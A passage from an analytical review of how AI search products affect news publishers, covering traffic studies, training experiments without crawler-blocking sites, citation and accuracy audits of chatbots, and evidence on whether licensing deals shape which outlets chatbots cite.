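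The gains were more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those that mainly exchange facts. This makes sense because people can learn from a summary which cable fits a monitor, but someone wondering whether to move to Paris may want to read the whole discussion and reply. It could also explain why Stack Overflow and Reddit fared so differently.

Adult communities differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so anything else that helped ordinary communities after August 2024 would count as an effect of the summaries in this comparison. Americans had also been seeing AI Overviews since May, so the "before" period already includes some exposure to them.

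The increase may not have lasted, either. After Google introduced AI Mode, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting fell by 59%. A short summary may lead a curious reader to Reddit, but a long conversation with Google can replace the visit. If so, predictions based on results from 2024 will be too optimistic for search products that work more like chatbots.

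### What newspapers publish

In Peyronnet's model, publishers with fewer visitors produce less. Zhao and Berman looked for signs of this by comparing the page code of news sites with that of 100 large online shops before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no sign that publishers were producing more text. News sites' use of code that marks articles and sections fell by about 31% relative to the shops, but that estimate is only marginally significant, and the drop could reflect new page designs rather than fewer articles.

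Interactive elements such as buttons and forms rose by 68% on news sites relative to the shops' sites, and advertising and tracking technology rose by 50%. Zhao and Berman interpret the pattern as a move towards richer pages that a chatbot can't easily copy. This is only partly convincing, because images and video, the most obvious kind of richer content, didn't grow significantly faster on news sites than on the shops' sites. More advertisements also don't make a page richer for the reader, and the increase could be an attempt to earn more from each remaining visit.

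Newspapers also didn't cut hiring of writers and editors more than hiring of other staff. After ChatGPT's release, the number of editorial job advertisements rose by about 7.6 relative to other roles. Hiring in general was falling after the pandemic, and editorial hiring seems to have fallen more slowly, so the relative rise doesn't mean that newsrooms were growing. Job advertisements also don't show redundancies, such as those at Business Insider, one of the 30 sites.

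These results all compare news sites with shops, or writers with other staff. They don't separate publishers that blocked crawlers or signed licences from those that did neither, so they can't show whether blocking or licensing affects what a newspaper produces.

### Does licence money pay for new work?

The traffic and hiring studies don't answer this question, and Zhao and Berman leave licensing to future research. Axios's new local newsrooms are the most direct example from the known deals. Le Monde's payments reward its journalists but don't necessarily lead to more reporting.

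Elsewhere, licence fees go into the same accounts as advertising and subscription revenue, so a publisher can spend them on reporters, debt or dividends. A publisher that announces a new reporting team might have hired it without the fees. Researchers could compare hiring and published articles at newspapers that signed deals with those at similar newspapers that didn't. They would have to account for developers choosing the strongest publishers, which were probably the most likely to be hiring already.

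## Experiments and audits: what closed content and paid deals do to AI answers

It isn't clear that licence fees pay for more reporting, but they may still improve the answers chatbot users get. To find out, researchers have trained models with and without the sites that object to AI crawlers. They have also asked finished chatbots thousands of questions and checked the answers and their sources.

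### Training without the closed sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models that differed only in the sites their text came from. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and removed every site whose robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. For another model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut it by about another 4%.

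Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and read 100 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average on ten general tests | Questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that refuse AI crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without the 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

Models trained without the closed sites did no worse on general knowledge. Fan and colleagues interpret their lower scores on the Times questions as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance. These models also did worse on facts from tables and lists and were easier to fool with subtly altered claims.

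Leaving out closed sites did the clearest harm in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the closed sites and trained it on 100 billion more. Including closed medical sites such as WebMD in this last stage raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Including closed news sites brought no consistent gain, but the medical sites held about ten times as much text, so they were much more likely to show an effect.

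The models lost so little partly because text from closed sites also appears elsewhere. After the filtering, passages matching New York Times articles were still about three-quarters as common as before, mostly because other sites had republished them.

### Does the result hold for larger models?

The general result probably carries over to today's far larger models better than the result for specific facts does. A model learns grammar, reasoning and widely known facts from the bulk of its text, and 92% of the text remained. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't remember much of what it reads about particular events. Its 28.9% on the Times questions is barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Because the small model never learned most of those facts, testing it can't show how much a large one would lose. Fan and colleagues accept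 that the gap may be wider for larger models.

The experiment also removed mostly old pages. Common Crawl, which supplied the text, obeys robots.txt, so pages published after a site blocked it were already missing from every version of the text. The test therefore shows that a model can do without the older pages of sites that later blocked crawlers, but not what happens when a model is trained without years of new reporting or medical research.

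For current events, retrieval matters far more than training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) switched off web search and asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's news. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, and some of the remaining correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

### How an audit works

Researchers audit retrieval by putting a fixed set of questions to several AI products at about the same time and saving the answers with their links. They then check whether each answer is right, whether the links work and which publishers they lead to.

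An audit's results depend heavily on whether the auditor requires the chatbot to find the original article or accepts the right fact from any source. They also depend on which version of the product the auditor tests, because a chatbot's website and its API can return quite different sources for the same question.

### Pages that chatbots read but don't credit

A chatbot can use a publisher's page without showing the reader a link to it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' replies to the same question. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the model's search log.

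Perplexity's models typically read ten pages and cited five. Google's Gemini models read four and cited none, and 92% of their answers had no clickable source. OpenAI's GPT-4o models read two and cited both.

OpenAI's record may look better than it is. About 7% of the links in its models' answers didn't appear in their logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removes pages from the log if the answer doesn't cite them. A page can also appear in a log without having influenced the answer. The logs come from models accessed through APIs in early 2025, and the companies' own apps may display links differently.

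Even so, the comparison shows that crediting few sources is partly a design choice. On identical questions, each extra page a model read led to between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. This affects what publishers earn from any licence that pays by use. If Gemini read a publisher's page but didn't cite it, the publisher would earn money under a contract that pays per retrieval but not under one that pays per citation.

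### How often chatbots get the news right

In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news article (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

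The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. More than three-quarters of Grok 3's answers linked to error pages.

Blocking AI crawlers didn't reliably keep publishers' content out of AI answers. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. Some tools may have found copies on other sites. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article.

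Later that year, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed four chatbots in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the chatbots routinely misrepresent the news in every language and territory tested.

The newest large audit is much more favourable. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, xAI's Grok 4 95.0%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%. OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini got only 69.0%.

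Grok's apparent improvement from 94% wrong to 95% right in a year mostly reflects an easier test. The Tow Center asked chatbots to identify the original article, while the later audit offered five possible answers and accepted the right one from any source. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. The chatbots did far worse on questions with a subtly false premise, answering between 19% and 70% of them correctly.

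Of the 1,497 errors in the main test, 39% happened because the chatbot found nothing useful and 33% because it relied on a different source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots gave the 10% to 12% found in English sources. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the right article. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source.

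### Do licensed publishers appear more often?

Some industry research compares publishers with and without deals, which none of these audits set out to do. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 129.3 million citations from seven AI search products in June 2026 to 91 licensing deals. Both companies sell services to people who want publicity, including in AI answers. On ChatGPT, pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal.

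Fame could explain some of that, since OpenAI mostly signs well-known publishers. A better test is to look at publishers that signed only with OpenAI. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT, and 45% more on the other products. A contract with OpenAI shouldn't affect the other products, so the 45% is a rough measure of what these publishers get for being large and well known. The advantage specific to ChatGPT is then:

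2.12 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.46, or about 46%.

Publishers that signed only with Google had no such advantage on Google's products, and those that signed only with Perplexity had almost none on Perplexity.

The contract may still not be the cause of the 46%. OpenAI could have picked publishers whose pages already suited the questions people ask ChatGPT. Licensed publishers also let OpenAI's crawlers in, while many unlicensed ones block them. The average covers only pages that a chatbot cited at least once, so it can't show whether a deal gets more of a publisher's pages into answers. It also reflects little news, since dated news articles made up only 5.1% of licensed publishers' citations, while lists of best products, buying guides and reviews made up 58.8%.

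In contrast, a smaller analysis by BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity campaigns, found little correlation between OpenAI's partnerships and ChatGPT's citations, but BuzzStream gives no figures.

The strongest sign that a deal affects AI answers comes from Germany, where Axel Springer, the owner of the newspapers Welt and Bild, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research collected more than 24,000 answers to German news questions over five weeks. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Welt and Bild supplied about 13% of the sources on ChatGPT's website but 2% through its API. Welt ranked first among sources on the website and 61st in the API.

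The newspapers' size, reputation and robots.txt files were the same in both cases, so those can't explain the difference by themselves. But ChatGPT's website favours familiar outlets in general. Public broadcasters, which have no such licence, rose from 12.2% of sources in the API to 34.6% on the website. Their share nearly tripled, while that of the two Axel Springer papers rose more than sixfold, so the licence may account for some of the extra increase. In its abstract, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* reports more generally that licensed outlets appear more often on the website.

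A comparison between companies supports the same conclusion. The German think tank Agora asked five AI systems for the latest news on politics, business, climate and migration, according to *The New Gatekeepers*, a summary by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs. ChatGPT cited Welt more often than its next nine most-cited sources combined. The other four systems, which could search the same web, most often cited public broadcasters. A term in OpenAI's contract with Axel Springer, Welt's publisher, might explain this. When the deal was signed, an unnamed source told the press that Axel Springer's content would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum.

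The UK evidence is less clear. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, asked four AI products 100 news questions in October and November 2025. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. But it also appeared in 53% of Gemini's, and BuzzStream knows of only one news publisher, the Associated Press, that licenses its work to Google for Gemini. The Guardian has no paywall and reports on almost everything, which may be enough to explain both figures.

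Other British results also count against the idea that ChatGPT simply promotes its partners. Reuters and The Independent, which have no known deal with OpenAI, were ChatGPT's second and third most-used sources. The Sun, whose owner News Corp has the largest known deal, appeared in 1% of answers.

There is little evidence on whether chatbots represent licensed publishers' content more accurately. In the Tow Center's test, Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that chatbots identified most accurately. But ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten articles from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI, and it didn't link to that one. The test used ten articles per publisher with one attempt at each, so neither result is strong evidence about licensing in general. Time's chief operating officer told CJR that the AI companies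 intended to show partners' content accurately but hadn't promised to get it right every time.

### What blocking explains

Publishers without deals are more likely to be missing from AI answers because they chose to block crawlers, which can make deals look more powerful than they are. The BBC, the clearest case, was absent from ChatGPT and Gemini in IPPR's test but appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that the BBC blocks AI crawlers, but this didn't keep it out of AI Overviews or Perplexity. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt but also works with other companies' crawlers. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT is therefore probably due more to its blocking crawlers than to any preference for publishers with deals.

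*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) shows that comparing sites that block with sites that don't can also mislead. Before September 2026, AI Overviews cited sites that blocked Google-Extended on 40% of the results pages where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47% for sites that blocked nothing. But Google-Extended doesn't control AI Overviews, so blocking it can't have caused the gap. The two groups must differ in some other way, such as the kind of pages they publish. Licensed and unlicensed publishers probably differ in similar ways.

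Since 31 August 2026, after an order from the UK's competition authority, Google has let any site leave AI Overviews without a penalty in ordinary search. Hardly any have left, so closing content to AI has so far taken little away from AI Overviews. A week after the change, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still appearing as sources, and Liu found no sign of a wider exit by mid-November. Many sites that refuse to let AI models train on their content seem willing to be cited by them, at least while their competitors are.

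### Better answers or fewer sources?

Supporters of licensing argue that it improves chatbots' answers by giving them reliable, current text. The audit of BBC news supports part of this argument. Most errors began with a missing or wrong article, and the chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right one. A direct feed should help them get the right article.

But developers mostly aren't buying the missing articles. The failures to find anything useful were concentrated in small local stories, such as incidents in a single village, while the known deals are mostly with national brands. OpenAI's recent licences with two Indian newspaper groups may help a little, although the groups' best-known papers are in English. For big stories, one publisher's text seems fairly easy to replace. Claude correctly answered 90.4% of the questions, all drawn from BBC articles, without once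 citing the BBC. A licence should add more when the facts appear nowhere else, as with the Associated Press's polling data on election night.

Users may not reward a developer that pays for better sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant link between the kind of news sources an answer cited and whether people preferred that answer, though people did prefer longer answers.

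Critics reply that deals narrow the range of sources. AI answers certainly do rely on few outlets. In IPPR's test, the top news brand on each product received 34% of its news citations on average. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with ordinary web traffic in 76 countries, using an index that adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. Ten equal outlets would score 1,000, and a single outlet with everything would score 10,000. In the typical country, the index for AI citations was higher than for traffic by a factor of:

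- 2.08 for Gemini
- 1.60 for Microsoft's Copilot
- 1.57 for Google's AI Overviews
- 1.35 for ChatGPT
- 1.23 for Grok.

Deals are unlikely to be the main cause of this concentration. OpenAI has signed far more news publishers than Google has, yet ChatGPT's citations were much less concentrated than Gemini's. Some concentration is almost unavoidable because an AI product cites only a few pages per answer. Earlier audits found that ordinary search engines also favour a few large outlets.

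The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that deals may have little effect on how many outlets share the attention but still help decide which one comes first, as seems to have happened with Welt. This doesn't have to tilt the answers politically. The Hamburg researchers found that the average political leaning of ChatGPT's sources was close to that of the German population, even with two conservative papers near the top. The deals would mainly hurt competitors without a contract, and IPPR worries most about small and local ones.

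### An experiment that would separate the two

A contract can give a chatbot extra text, and it can also give the publisher a better position in the answers. The extra text should make answers more accurate, while the better position should make them less varied. Existing audits see only the combined result. A developer could separate the two by sending each question at random to one of four versions of its chatbot:

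| | Ranking ignores licences | Ranking favours licensed publishers |
|---|---|---|
| **Open text only** | Version A | Version B |
| **Open and licensed text** | Version C | Version D |

If C gives more accurate answers than A, the licensed text is useful. If D cites fewer outlets than C, favouring partners narrows the sources. Graders shouldn't know which version produced each answer, and the questions should cover both local and national stories. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92%, the developer would need about 3,200 questions per version, a small number for a popular chatbot.

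Only the developer can run this test, because outsiders can't switch off a licensed feed. Outsiders could still ask the same questions before and after a contract starts or ends, using both the chatbot it covers and rivals it doesn't. New deals are hard to study this way because they often become public only after they begin, but an expiry date gives some warning. Reddit's first licences are due to expire by January 2027, so researchers have only a few weeks left to collect a "before" measurement.
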